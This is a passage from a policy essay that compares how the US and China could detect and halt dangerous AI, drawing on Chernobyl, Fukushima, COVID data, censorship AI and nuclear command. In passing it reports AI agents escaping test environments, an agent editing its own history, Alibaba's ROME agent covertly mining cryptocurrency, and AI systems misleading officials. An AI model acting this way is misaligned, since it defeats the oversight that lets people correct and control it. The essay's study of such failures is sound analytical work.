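The fastest government halt of a frontier model in 2026 happened in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 barring every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. The Commerce Department used its existing export control powers, without new legislation or a court ruling.

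*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that Amazon raised the alarm after finding what the government considered a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had an interest in playing the problem down. But it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute, and complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

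The department lifted the order on June 30. In a letter seen by Ghaffary and Eastland (*US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had pledged to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

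| Case | What set it off | Time until the order | Time from order to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group share sale, 2020 | Founder's criticism of regulators | 10 days | Immediate |
| Meta's purchase of Manus, 2025–26 | Chinese technology leaving the country | About 4 months | Up to 46 days for Meta to cut ties |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Reported way around safeguards | Under 2 weeks after Fable's release | Same day |

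The comparison is a little unfair to China, since undoing a merger takes longer than cutting off access to a model that runs on its maker's computers. Still, it refutes the simple claim that autocracies act faster. An American president's officials can stop a product as abruptly as Chinese officials can, if an existing legal power extends that far. It is uncertain whether export controls do. Ghaffary and Eastland note that the order raised legal questions about using them to regulate access to AI models. An American company could have asked a court to decide that question, but going to court would have done Ant Group little good.

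The order was also limited as a safety measure because it dealt only with access. Controlling access matters if the danger is a human hacker, but the order would not have stopped Anthropic's American staff from running the models. It is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the government could halt a system that had become dangerous inside the company.

### Washington in the autumn of 2026

Three months later the government did far less, despite far louder warnings. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down, and within hours Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed.

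Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that dozens of lawmakers had proposals, including a new federal agency like those for aviation and nuclear energy, a special session on AI, and mandatory testing with government experts. One bipartisan House bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. But the House had four working days left before its members went home to campaign, and responsibility for AI was divided among many committees. The Straits Times reported that none of the House bills looked close to becoming law before the break.

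President Trump preferred an agreement, and on September 29 he signed a one-page accord at the White House with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists its four measures: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to make sure problems get fixed. The accord has no legal force or penalties, and it leaves open who would choose the auditors and what standards those auditors would apply. Trump called it "morally binding," and Musk described it as "grading each other's homework," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

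The most concrete halt of the month came from a company, OpenAI, which held back its planned Astra 6.1 model on September 28 because the model had failed the company's own safety tests.

The Democrats then won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November's midterm elections, according to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against the Republicans. He also reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep safety rules for AI even if the rules slow development.

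Even so, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the practice of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate. The Democrats will be four short. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably win those four votes, because several Republican senators already want to act. The presidential veto is a much bigger obstacle. Overriding one takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everybody votes, so the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin doubts that any bill strong enough to matter would win that many Republican votes at present levels of concern.

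Congress has other ways to act. It can attach provisions to the annual defense bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto, and the Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. Committees can make company staff testify under oath about what models they are training and which test results they have withheld. Wiblin also wants California to legislate as a stopgap. None of these measures would shut down a system quickly, but the government could learn from hearings which system to worry about.

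The new Congress does not meet until January 2027. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that, as of early December, the future leaders of Congress had not agreed on which ideas to put into a bill or on whether federal rules should replace state rules.

### Would binding rules lose the race to China?

The main argument against acting quickly was competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China," and that this would threaten every American. Johnson was objecting to haste, but Trump has cited the race as a reason to oppose restrictions in general. On the day of the accord, he promised never to "stifle" the technology, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*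 (2026).

The argument has some force, because rules that bind only American companies would give Chinese companies time to catch up. Even Amodei, after asking for a slowdown, said at the White House that whoever wins AI wins.

But in the same remarks Trump said that America was "leading by a lot," and a country with a long lead can give up some of it without falling behind. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the largest training runs for released Chinese models used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the proposed export controls. Chinese companies remain short of computing power. The June order cut customers off from two of America's best models for 18 days, and in October ChinaTalk still described Chinese companies as fast followers.

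China's leaders may not be in the race Johnson has in mind, either. Schaefer, in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, reads their tighter regulation, willingness to slow model releases and hard line on imports of Nvidia chips as part of a decade-long plan. On that reading, they care most about whose technology the developing world will use and who writes the global rules. If so, an American pause of a few months would harm the United States much less than Johnson fears.

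Some rules would help the United States compete. Wiblin argues that the Chinese government may well be able to steal the weights of American models, in which case each advance by an American lab could also benefit China. He suggests making companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. He also favors tighter controls on chip exports, partly because they would give the United States more leverage in negotiating a treaty. Senator Chris Van Hollen called in September for urgent talks with China on shared safety rules and testing.

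These replies are most convincing for short pauses and for rules about security and testing. They are less convincing for a long halt that only one side observes, and there is no guarantee that China would join. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times dismissed Anthropic's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War" tactic.

### Checks and balances, or one president?

In the autumn of 2026, the main obstacle to an emergency halt on AI was that Trump did not share Coxon's fears, rather than that divided government was too slow. He did not need Congress for such a halt. In June, under the same Congress and Constitution, his officials had stopped two models in an evening. If he had shared Coxon's fears in September, he could at least have tried something similar, and perhaps left the courts to sort out the legal questions later.

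Lasting rules take longer. Even a president who wanted a law would have had to wait for Congress, which was slow because both parties were divided, the Senate's bipartisan bill on catastrophic risks had no published text, and an election was weeks away. The filibuster also makes it harder to pass a law. Unlike the veto, which is part of the Constitution, the filibuster is a Senate rule that a simple majority could abolish, so senators choose to keep the delay it causes.

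This problem is worse in an autocracy. If Xi were the one who thought AI needed no guardrails, no number of votes could override him, and no midterm election would give his critics control of a legislature. China looks faster on AI safety only to the extent that its leader wants it. As argued in the last section, any one of several bodies should be able to stop a system on its own. The United States came closest to that in June, but the body involved answered to the president, so the outcome again depended on one person's judgment.

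However, the American correction may come too late, because replacing leaders every four years works well only for mistakes that a country can survive for that long. Trump's term lasts until January 2029, and Wiblin thinks the next two years may be the most important in the history of AI.

### Moving fast in the wrong direction

An institution that can stop an AI system quickly can usually also start or restart one quickly. The department that halted Fable 5 allowed it to resume after 18 days, based on private talks and a letter. The public had no way to tell whether the danger had passed or had ever existed.

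China's zero-COVID policy shows how the power to act fast can go wrong over time. Wuhan's health authorities reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on December 31, 2019, and on January 23 the government sealed off the city of 11 million. The lockdowns that followed contained the virus well for two years. Vaccines arrived, more contagious variants spread, and most other countries reopened, but the government kept the policy. In the spring of 2022 it shut most of Shanghai's 25 million people in their homes for about two months. No court or legislature could force a review. The government abruptly dropped the policy that December, soon after street protests in several cities and before many of the oldest people had received enough vaccine doses.

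Democracies also moved fast in that emergency. Italy went from its first known local outbreak to a national lockdown in under three weeks, although it had already seen what happened in Wuhan. Emergency powers gave elected governments much of the speed of an autocracy, and courts, parliaments and newspapers then argued about when the emergency measures should end. The big difference between the two systems was how easily they could change course later.

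The AI equivalent of zero-COVID would be a leader committing the state to a system, such as one that manages policing or military logistics, and officials keeping it running after it has started to go wrong. Protests helped to end zero-COVID, whose restrictions were obvious to anyone confined to an apartment in Shanghai. But citizens might not know that an AI system was misleading the officials who relied on it, so similar protests might never begin.

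### Would Chinese control be worse than American control?

People who worry about AI have argued about this directly. Tomás B. (2025), in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, put the question to readers of the online forum LessWrong. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. The rest of the title refers to the Chinese Communist Party and the US government.)

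The most popular reply, by Erich Grunewald, favored the United States on grounds of oversight. He wrote that censorship and state control of the media would make AGI development in China less transparent, so the world would be less likely to learn of near-disasters and reckless decisions. He cited the suppression of information about the origins of COVID. The United States also has voters, courts, nonprofits and a free press, which could push a government project to behave responsibly or stop someone who used an early AGI to seize power. Another commenter, Jackson Wagner, asked where China's equivalents of the British and American AI safety institutes were, and whether anyone at a Chinese lab had ever resigned in protest. Wagner's first point has been somewhat weaker since 2025, because state-backed testers in China now at least look for deception and loss of control.

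One reply to Grunewald is that the American advantage would not last. The commenter sanyer expected a superintelligent AI to undermine checks and balances from within, for much the same reasons as Katzke and Futerman. Another commenter, Afterimage, expected both governments to take over their countries' AI projects as the projects became powerful, and worried mainly about who would be in charge at the time. Afterimage thought the best argument for the United States was that Trump would be out of office in under four years. This argument works only if powerful AI does not arrive before then, or if whoever controls it still allows elections.

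The best oversight argument for Chinese control of powerful AI is that the party's leaders want to protect their own power. They have spent decades preventing any army, company, church or billionaire from becoming a rival. They would surely see a machine that ignored their orders as another rival, and they can suppress one without waiting for a vote. On this argument, distrust of the party's motives is a reason to expect it to keep AI under control. The Ant Group case fits this argument.

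But the argument covers only state control, and Grunewald was worried about public control too. It also assumes that the leaders would find out in time. Jack Ma gave his speech in public, but leaders will learn of an AI system quietly going wrong inside a company or ministry only if an engineer or official reports it, and that person may have good reasons to keep quiet.

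## Do governments that punish bad news learn of AI failures too late?

The Soviet census of January 1937 counted about 162 million people, millions fewer than Stalin had led the country to expect, partly because so many had died in the famine of 1932–33. Stalin suppressed the results and had the officials in charge shot. The next census, in 1939, reported 170 million people. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute cites the executions as an extreme example of what can happen to official statistics without checks and balances.

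Few officials today expect to die for reporting a statistic, but anyone who has to report an AI failure may face a milder version of the same choice.

### Why frightened officials keep quiet

Suppose an official discovers that a ministry's AI system has been making serious mistakes. Reporting the failure will bring a punishment *R*, perhaps a lost promotion. Hiding it will bring a worse punishment *C*, but only if somebody else reveals the failure, which has probability *q*. A selfish official will hide it whenever *q* × *C* is less than *R*. If getting caught is four times as bad as confessing, the official will hide the failure whenever the chance of discovery is below 25%.

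If a ruler responds to cover-ups by doubling every punishment, officials have no more reason to report failures than before, because the penalty for admitting a failure doubles along with the penalty for hiding one. Punishing honest failure less would help, as would making cover-ups more likely to be discovered. Reporters, opposition politicians and independent auditors routinely make discovery more likely, but autocrats tend to see all of them as threats.

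A ruler also learns very little when frightened officials report no problems. Suppose one in five ministries has a serious problem with its AI system. If officials report nine out of ten such problems, a ministry that reports none has only about a 2% chance of having one. If fear leads them to report only one in ten, the chance is about 18%, barely lower than the 20% chance before any reports.

Fear can also change whom rulers appoint. *Why did Putin invade Ukraine?*, a working paper that models how dictatorships decay, argues that repression makes dictators safer for now but gives them more to lose later. They therefore choose subordinates more for loyalty and less for competence, which leads to worse decisions and more repression. Even a rational dictator can end up in an information bubble this way. With AI, incompetence might be harder to fix than dishonesty, because a minister chosen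 for loyalty may not notice that a system has gone wrong.

Elected leaders dislike bad news too. On August 1, 2025, hours after a weak jobs report, Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics and accused her of rigging the figures. The next month the bureau announced that the economy had probably added 911,000 fewer jobs in the year to March than first estimated. In the calculation above, the firing raised *R*, but *q* was still high because private companies publish their own payroll data and many economists would have noticed faked figures.

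### When software learns from false reports

*Spirals of Delusion*, by the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), argues that AI can make officials' dishonesty more harmful, even though it might look like a way around it. Machine learning makes predictions from patterns in data, so if local officials have inflated their figures, the predictions of a system trained on those figures will reflect the inflation. To the ruler, these predictions look like independent, mathematical confirmation of the officials' figures. The ruler acts on them, officials report that the policy succeeded, and those reports go into the next round of training.

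One example is software that picks out likely dissidents from arrest records. If the police have mostly arrested members of one group, the software sends them back to that group, and the new arrests seem to prove it right. Software that American police use can go wrong in the same way. But in a democracy the people it singles out can protest, sue or call a newspaper, and this sometimes gets the bias corrected, while in an autocracy everyone with the power to correct it may share it.

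Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* that his essay was a reply to Harari. In 2018 Harari had argued that AI might turn the concentration of information from the great weakness of autocracies into their great strength. He later warned that an AI could manipulate a dictator, which suggests that AI could instead weaken autocracies. Farrell admits that his own essay offered only "plausibility claims" and that nobody should have staked their life on it.

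The political scientist Eddie Yang has since provided some evidence. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* describes an "authoritarian data problem," in which people who expect censorship avoid forbidden subjects or write in code, so their posts give software few clear examples of dissent to learn from. Yang used a real censorship model from a Chinese company to score 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression. Farrell reports that training on more of the same data barely helped, while adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, helped significantly. China's censors can therefore make up for some of the missing data with posts from abroad.

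In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026) is more doubtful that foreign data solves the problem. He points out that people inside China use different slang from people on Western sites, and that in simulations the added data did not make up for the bias. Human censors still make the final judgment in ambiguous cases. When people protested against China's COVID restrictions by holding up blank sheets of paper, the government was slow to respond, and a system trained to look for forbidden words would have found none on the sheets.

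Yang tested censorship with software much weaker than today's, and a 2026 model might well decode a pun that the older software could not. But no model, however capable, can recover a fact that nobody recorded. If engineers at a power company do not write down that the AI controlling the grid keeps misjudging demand, another AI will not find the problem in the company's reports.

Some of this distortion also reaches democracies. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, notes that Baidu Baike, a government-backed Chinese encyclopedia, had over 27 million entries, while the Chinese Wikipedia had 1.3 million. ChatGPT's answer to why Mao Zedong was a great leader contained more praise in Chinese than in English. An American official who relies on AI to summarize Chinese sources on an accident could get the Chinese Communist Party's version without realizing it.

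### What satellites and death counts reveal

Governments of all kinds want their economies to look good. Martinez (2017), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used satellite images to find out which ones exaggerate their growth. Places get brighter at night as their economies grow, and governments cannot easily fake this. Martinez compared night lights with reported growth in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. For the same increase in light, more autocratic countries reported more growth. The main estimate is that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. Over 21 years, a government doing this would report total growth of 75% when the true figure was 52%.

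The gap remained after Martinez adjusted for many differences between countries, which makes it less likely that autocracies just have economies that produce less light. It was also larger where governments had stronger reasons to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2022), Martinez said the exaggeration was concentrated in public investment and government consumption. Autocracies did not inflate their trade figures, which outsiders can check. The calculation about *q* predicts this, since people lie less where others can catch them.

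AI failures also differ in whether anyone else has a record of them. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had its own record of the event, much as a trading partner has its own record of a shipment. But if an AI system misleads a ministry's planners, there may be no second record.

Annaka (2021), in *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases*, infers that less transparent governments were probably hiding COVID-19 deaths. Democracies reported more deaths per person than autocracies, which some researchers took as a sign that autocracies had handled the virus better. Annaka compared 108 countries and, after adjusting for age, wealth, testing and other differences, found no statistically significant link between reported deaths and how democratic a country was. Reported deaths were linked to transparency, measured by how completely a government had supplied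 data to the World Bank. Countries at the 75th percentile of transparency reported about 36% more deaths than otherwise similar countries at the 25th. Transparency presumably does not cause deaths, so Annaka attributes the gap to concealment.

This result suggests that a government's openness may matter more than whether it holds elections. The two are moderately correlated (0.40 or 0.55, depending on the measure of democracy). The 36% might be too low, because Annaka adjusts for the number of confirmed cases, which a secretive government could also have hidden. On the other hand, the transparency scores date from 2010 and may reflect other things that secretive countries have in common.

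*Political regime and COVID 19 death rate* (Cassan and Van Steenvoort, 2021) followed 137 countries daily through the first year of the pandemic. In the early months, differences such as younger populations and fewer hospital beds explained nearly all of the gap in reported death rates between autocracies and democracies. Later they did not, and the paper estimates that manipulation may have hidden about 400,000 deaths, or 13% of the world total. *Regime type and data manipulation* found that the best predictors of deliberate undercounting were a lack of independent opposition parties and of free and fair elections, which gives elections a bigger role than Annaka does.

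A government can also hide deaths without making up any numbers. Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, compared official COVID-19 deaths with excess deaths, meaning deaths above the usual number for the time of year. On average, the gap was larger in autocracies. They point out that a narrow definition of a COVID death, such as one that leaves out people who died at home, is enough to produce a low count. An AI regulator could do the same by counting an incident only when a system "escapes," in which case the British tests described earlier would have had no incidents.

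But these studies measure what governments told the public, and a dictator who publishes a growth rate of 2.7% may know that the true rate is 2%. They are good evidence that autocracies deceive others, but weaker evidence that autocrats are deceived themselves. Some of the deception probably starts well below the ruler, because lower-level officials supply the figures and China for decades promoted local officials partly for economic growth. None of the studies measured how long the truth took to reach the top, which would matter most in an AI emergency.

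### Do autocracies have more accidents?

Industrial accidents are a closer comparison in one respect, because they involve technology that has failed. *Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters* (Yamamura, 2011) used data on industrial, transport and similar disasters in 98 countries from 1984 onward. More corrupt countries averaged 2.58 disasters a year, compared with 1.17 in less corrupt ones. Much of that gap has other causes, but after adjustment for income, population and lasting differences between countries, a one-point improvement on a six-point corruption scale was still associated with roughly 9% to 12% fewer disasters. Another method, meant to isolate the effect of corruption, gave much larger estimates, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

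Yamamura suggests that bribes let unqualified people get licenses, and that corrupt officials prefer big construction projects to maintenance. A company could similarly bribe an inspector to pass an AI model that failed its safety tests. But corruption is not the same as autocracy. China and India both had exceptionally many disasters, presumably largely because they are so big, and India is a democracy. International disaster records may also miss accidents that secretive governments hide, which would make those governments look safer than they are.

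In *Do sanctions spell disaster?* (2020), Elena McLean and Taehee Whang found that economic sanctions increased accident damage only in countries that were not democracies. Companies under sanctions produce less, which should mean fewer accidents, but they also earn less and may spend less on safety. McLean and Whang's explanation is that voters can more easily remove politicians in a democracy, so the politicians have more reason to enforce safety rules when companies are short of money.

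American limits on chip exports put Chinese AI companies under somewhat similar pressure. A lab short of computing power must divide it between training new models and testing them for safety. If the finding about sanctions carries over, the Chinese government would be less likely than an elected one to insist on the testing. It may well not carry over, because a chip shortage also slows the development of the most dangerous models, and McLean and Whang studied accidents that citizens could see.

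Democratic governments can also choose to regulate lightly. *Pro-Market Policies and Major Industrial Disasters*, which covers 127 countries from 1981 to 2011, found that major industrial disasters were more common where governments had adopted pro-market reforms. Elections might therefore do little for AI safety if voters elect a government that wants to leave AI companies alone.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

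Chernobyl is the most famous example of an autocracy's information problem. Soviet specialists had known for years that this type of reactor could become unstable at low power, and tests in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power instead of reducing it. Nobody properly explained this to the operators at Chernobyl. On April 26, 1986, they pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the reactor surged and exploded. The plant's director then reported to Moscow that the reactor was intact. The authorities began to evacuate the nearest town a day and a half after the explosion. They did not tell the public until April 28, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation.

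Drexel and Kelley (2023), in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, use Chernobyl as a warning about China, where they think the risk of an AI accident is greatest. During the Cold War people feared a nuclear exchange, but the worst nuclear disaster of the period came from simple safety failures at a power station, and an authoritarian government then handled it badly. Drexel and Kelley expect something similar with AI, where people focus on military competition but an engineer's mistake might do the damage.

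Drexel and Kelley's main reason is what they call disaster amnesia. The Chinese government suppresses news of accidents to protect itself from criticism, so the public cannot demand change and companies do not learn from the accidents. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, the wreckage was buried. Drexel and Kelley think disaster amnesia helps explain why nearly 80% of Chinese people in a 2022 survey believed AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Drexel repeats a remark he had heard that America is in its "Black Mirror phase" with technology while China is still in its "Star Trek phase."

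Most of Drexel and Kelley's examples of disasters come from autocracies, but the deadliest industrial accident in history, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, happened in democratic India. Fukushima is a better counterexample because Japan is rich and has competent officials, free elections and a free press.

In 2008 staff at TEPCO, the company that owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 meters. The plant's defenses were designed for about 6 meters. TEPCO did not build higher defenses, and it did not tell the regulator about the calculation until March 7, 2011, four days before a tsunami flooded the plant and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power.

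TEPCO's managers kept quiet even though they had no dictator to fear, because higher defenses were expensive and the regulator was reluctant to argue. Some of the same conditions exist in American AI policy. The government wants its AI companies to beat China, and the September accord did not settle who would choose the companies' auditors.

The two countries differed more after the accidents. Japan took all its reactors offline within 14 months and moved nuclear regulation out of the ministry that promoted it. The Japanese commission could demand documents, held its hearings in public and published its criticisms of the government. Soviet officials gave foreign experts a surprisingly detailed account of Chernobyl in August 1986, but it mostly blamed the operators. Engineers had modified the other Soviet reactors by 1991, so the country did learn from the accident, but the public and the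 disgraced operators had to wait until that year for a Soviet commission to fully acknowledge the design faults.

### What Chinese developers disclose

The containment failures of 2026 that became public involved American companies and a British agency, although Drexel and Kelley's argument might lead one to expect the first serious AI accidents in China. Chinese companies do not seem to have published anything comparable to the incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic. The closest is a technical paper from the end of 2025, in which Alibaba researchers described an experimental agent called ROME. During training, the agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, without being told to do either. The researchers found out because Alibaba's firewall flagged the traffic. The incident took up a few paragraphs of a long paper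 about something else, and few people noticed it until months later. Still, the paper shows that Chinese engineers can sometimes disclose such a failure.

A company may report no failures because it has found none, rather than because it is hiding them. Anthropic had to search 141,006 test runs to find three cases. At that rate, a smaller lab with 10,000 similar runs would have about a 19% chance of finding at least one. The real chance could be much higher or lower, since Anthropic's cases came from a particular misconfiguration. A Chinese lab may also never have searched. In the United States, one company's disclosure prompted another to search its records, which cannot happen if no company discloses first.

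The Chinese government may also learn of failures that the public does not hear about. Since November 2025, for example, Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. If companies comply, the state could have more control over AI than the lack of public reports suggests, while the public would still have little. Foreigners would not hear about these failures either, even if the same ones could happen to them.

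Outside testers supply some of the missing information. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. That result is old by AI standards, comes from a rival government and concerns misuse more than loss of control. The British institute found that Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment, which is closer to the failures of 2026.

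Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone with enough computing power can examine them without the maker's cooperation, which outside researchers usually need to look closely at a leading American model. But a downloaded model contains no record of what earlier versions did inside the company's data center, so outsiders still depend on an employee, a regulator or the company to tell them.

### Can a ruler build private channels?

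Autocrats know that their officials lie to them, and they have other sources of information. Farrell describes opinion polls whose results only officials may see, and petition systems that let citizens complain about local government. Journalists at China's state news agency also write confidential reports for the leadership about things that newspapers may not print. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then a provincial party chief and later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador that GDP figures were "man-made," and that he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead.

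These channels may be good enough to keep a government in power. LFC, a commenter on Farrell's post, argued that China's rulers have managed since 1949 with informants and reports from local officials, and do not need especially accurate data about what people think. This argument seems a fair reply to anyone who expects bad information to bring down the Communist Party, but it is less reassuring about accidents. A government can survive for decades and still make disastrous mistakes, as Mao's did when officials hid the early signs of famine during the Great Leap Forward.

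China has tested a private channel for emergencies. According to Drexel and Kelley, the authorities covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for about four months, then spent $850 million on public health systems designed to prevent another cover-up. When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local officials again suppressed the news, and China did not acknowledge the risk of human-to-human transmission until January 20. By then seven million people had left the city. The delay had fallen from months to weeks, but it was still too long for that virus.

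An AI emergency could move faster. Even the British institute, which was watching its own tests, took three days to notice what its agents were doing. A confidential report that passed through a company, a city government and a ministry would probably take longer, and anyone along the way who had approved the system would have a reason to soften the report.

A government could bypass some of these people by requiring data centers to send machine records of what AI agents do straight to a central regulator, much as Li preferred electricity figures to official statistics. This would help with officials who lie, provided they cannot choose what the machines record, but it would help less with an agent that edits its own history, as one did in the British tests. The regulator would also need AI to read so many records, so the ruler would have to trust that AI.

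## Do rulers who distrust their officers hand more decisions to machines?

Rulers who distrust their officers' reports may also be reluctant to let those officers make decisions. They might prefer an AI system because it has no relatives to enrich and, as far as they know, is not planning a coup. If many autocrats reasoned this way, they would give AI more power over their armed forces than elected leaders would, and they would have fewer experienced people left to take over when the AI went wrong.

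Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case of states trying to keep control of a dangerous technology. Every nuclear-armed government has had to decide how much to trust the officers who look after its weapons.

### Always and never

Leaders want their nuclear weapons always to fire when ordered and never to fire otherwise, a problem the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. Arceneaux's *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* explains why it is hard to have both. A state that fears a surprise attack can keep its weapons assembled and let local commanders fire them without waiting for orders from the capital. An enemy then cannot disarm it by killing its leader or cutting its communications, but a commander who panics or rebels could start a nuclear war. If the state instead takes its weapons apart and stores the pieces in different places, a rogue commander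 can do little, but an enemy may strike before the state can reassemble them.

Specialists call control assertive if leaders keep the ability to launch to themselves, and delegative if they give it to lower-ranking officers. The difference matters most when officers lose contact with headquarters. An assertive system then usually fails safe, meaning nobody fires, while officers in a delegative system can still launch.

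Machines have helped leaders keep control since the 1960s. One example is the permissive action link, a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon so that an officer can guard the weapon without being able to use it, though a determined person with enough time might still get around the lock. The lock takes a decision away from officers without giving it to a machine, because leaders still decide whether to go to war.

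### When leaders let go

A leader who wants to use a nuclear weapon must eventually give someone else the practical ability to launch it. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications), argues that every nuclear state therefore delegates this ability, and that the useful question is when. But the leader may keep the legal authority to launch throughout.

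The United States delegated control of nuclear weapons in peacetime during the Cold War, and Britain still does. A British submarine carries everything its crew needs to launch, including a letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if the submarine loses contact with the government. Pakistan probably keeps tight control in peacetime but would delegate early in a crisis, before Indian attacks could cut off its units in the field. Narang suggests that Pakistan might then have ten red lines instead of one, because each brigadier with a battery of nuclear missiles would have to judge whether the country's existence was at stake. North Korea probably has a similar plan. China seems to wait longest to delegate, perhaps until after a nuclear attack on its territory.

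Much of this is inference, since governments hide these procedures, but practice does not divide neatly by regime type. China and North Korea are both closed autocracies, yet their rulers seem to give up direct control at very different points. India, a democracy whose elected civilians control its forces, has historically been closer to China than to Britain.

A government that hands over control does not necessarily trust whoever receives it. Narang points out that a state might delegate in peacetime because it has great confidence in its officers and procedures, or because it expects to lose contact with those officers almost as soon as a war starts. Pakistan may briefly have been in the second position during its 1999 war with India.

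### Enemies abroad and enemies at home

Arceneaux tries to explain why regional nuclear powers, meaning those other than the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, make different choices. In his theory, those choices depend on whether a state has a nearby enemy with much stronger conventional forces, whether its rulers face serious threats at home, and, if neither is true, how much autonomy its armed forces have.

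| Stronger enemy nearby? | Serious threat to the regime at home? | Military autonomy | When officers should get the ability to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Makes no difference | In peacetime |
| Yes | Yes | Makes no difference | Early in a crisis |
| No | Yes | Makes no difference | Late in a crisis |
| No | No | High | In peacetime |
| No | No | Low | Late in a crisis |

A weaker state delegates control of nuclear weapons to its officers to warn its enemy that even a conventional invasion could turn nuclear. France did this in the Cold War, when it gave its First Army the ability to use battlefield nuclear weapons against Soviet forces. Threats at home discourage delegation, because a ruler who fears a coup does not want potential rivals to have the bomb. Armed forces generally prefer to run their own weapons, and they get to do so if civilians are used to leaving such decisions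 to them.

Pakistan faces an enemy with stronger forces and has had four military takeovers. The locks on its nuclear weapons reportedly need a twelve-digit code, but technical teams on the bases can probably bypass them in an emergency. Pakistan also screens everyone in the nuclear program every two years, checking their finances, politics and associates. But the army runs the arsenal and has used its control to keep elected politicians out, so this is not a simple case of a ruler distrusting officers.

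In India, civilians distrust the military. At least until the mid-2000s, the atomic energy department kept the nuclear material, the defense research agency kept the other warhead parts, and the armed forces had only the missiles and aircraft. Arun Prakash, a retired admiral, told Arceneaux that civilians feared the weapons would give the military too much power at home. Indian politicians took more precautions against their army than British politicians took against the Royal Navy, even though India's army has never seized power. Britain does not use coded locks on its submarines, on the grounds that a launch requires too many people for one rogue officer to carry it out.

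Arceneaux's earlier dissertation, *Beyond the Rubicon* (2019), also examines apartheid South Africa. According to Narang, the country kept its six bombs disassembled in peacetime, and political, military and scientific representatives all had to take part in assembling one.

By Arceneaux's own count, his theory correctly predicts nine of ten cases. That is impressive for such a simple theory, but some of the classifications required judgment. For example, he counts Britain as safe from a stronger enemy because the English Channel and allied armies stood between it and the Soviet Union. He also counts North Korea as a success, although hardly anyone outside the country knows how it controls its weapons. Still, the theory does better than the older expectation, contradicted by both India and Pakistan, that stable relations between civilians and soldiers lead to delegation and unstable ones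 to tight control.

These cases suggest that distrustful leaders move decisions up the chain of command, separate the parts and add locks. They also suggest that fear of an enemy can lead leaders to give officers a dangerous ability without trusting them very much. Leaders can do either without handing decisions to machines.

### What Perimeter left to people

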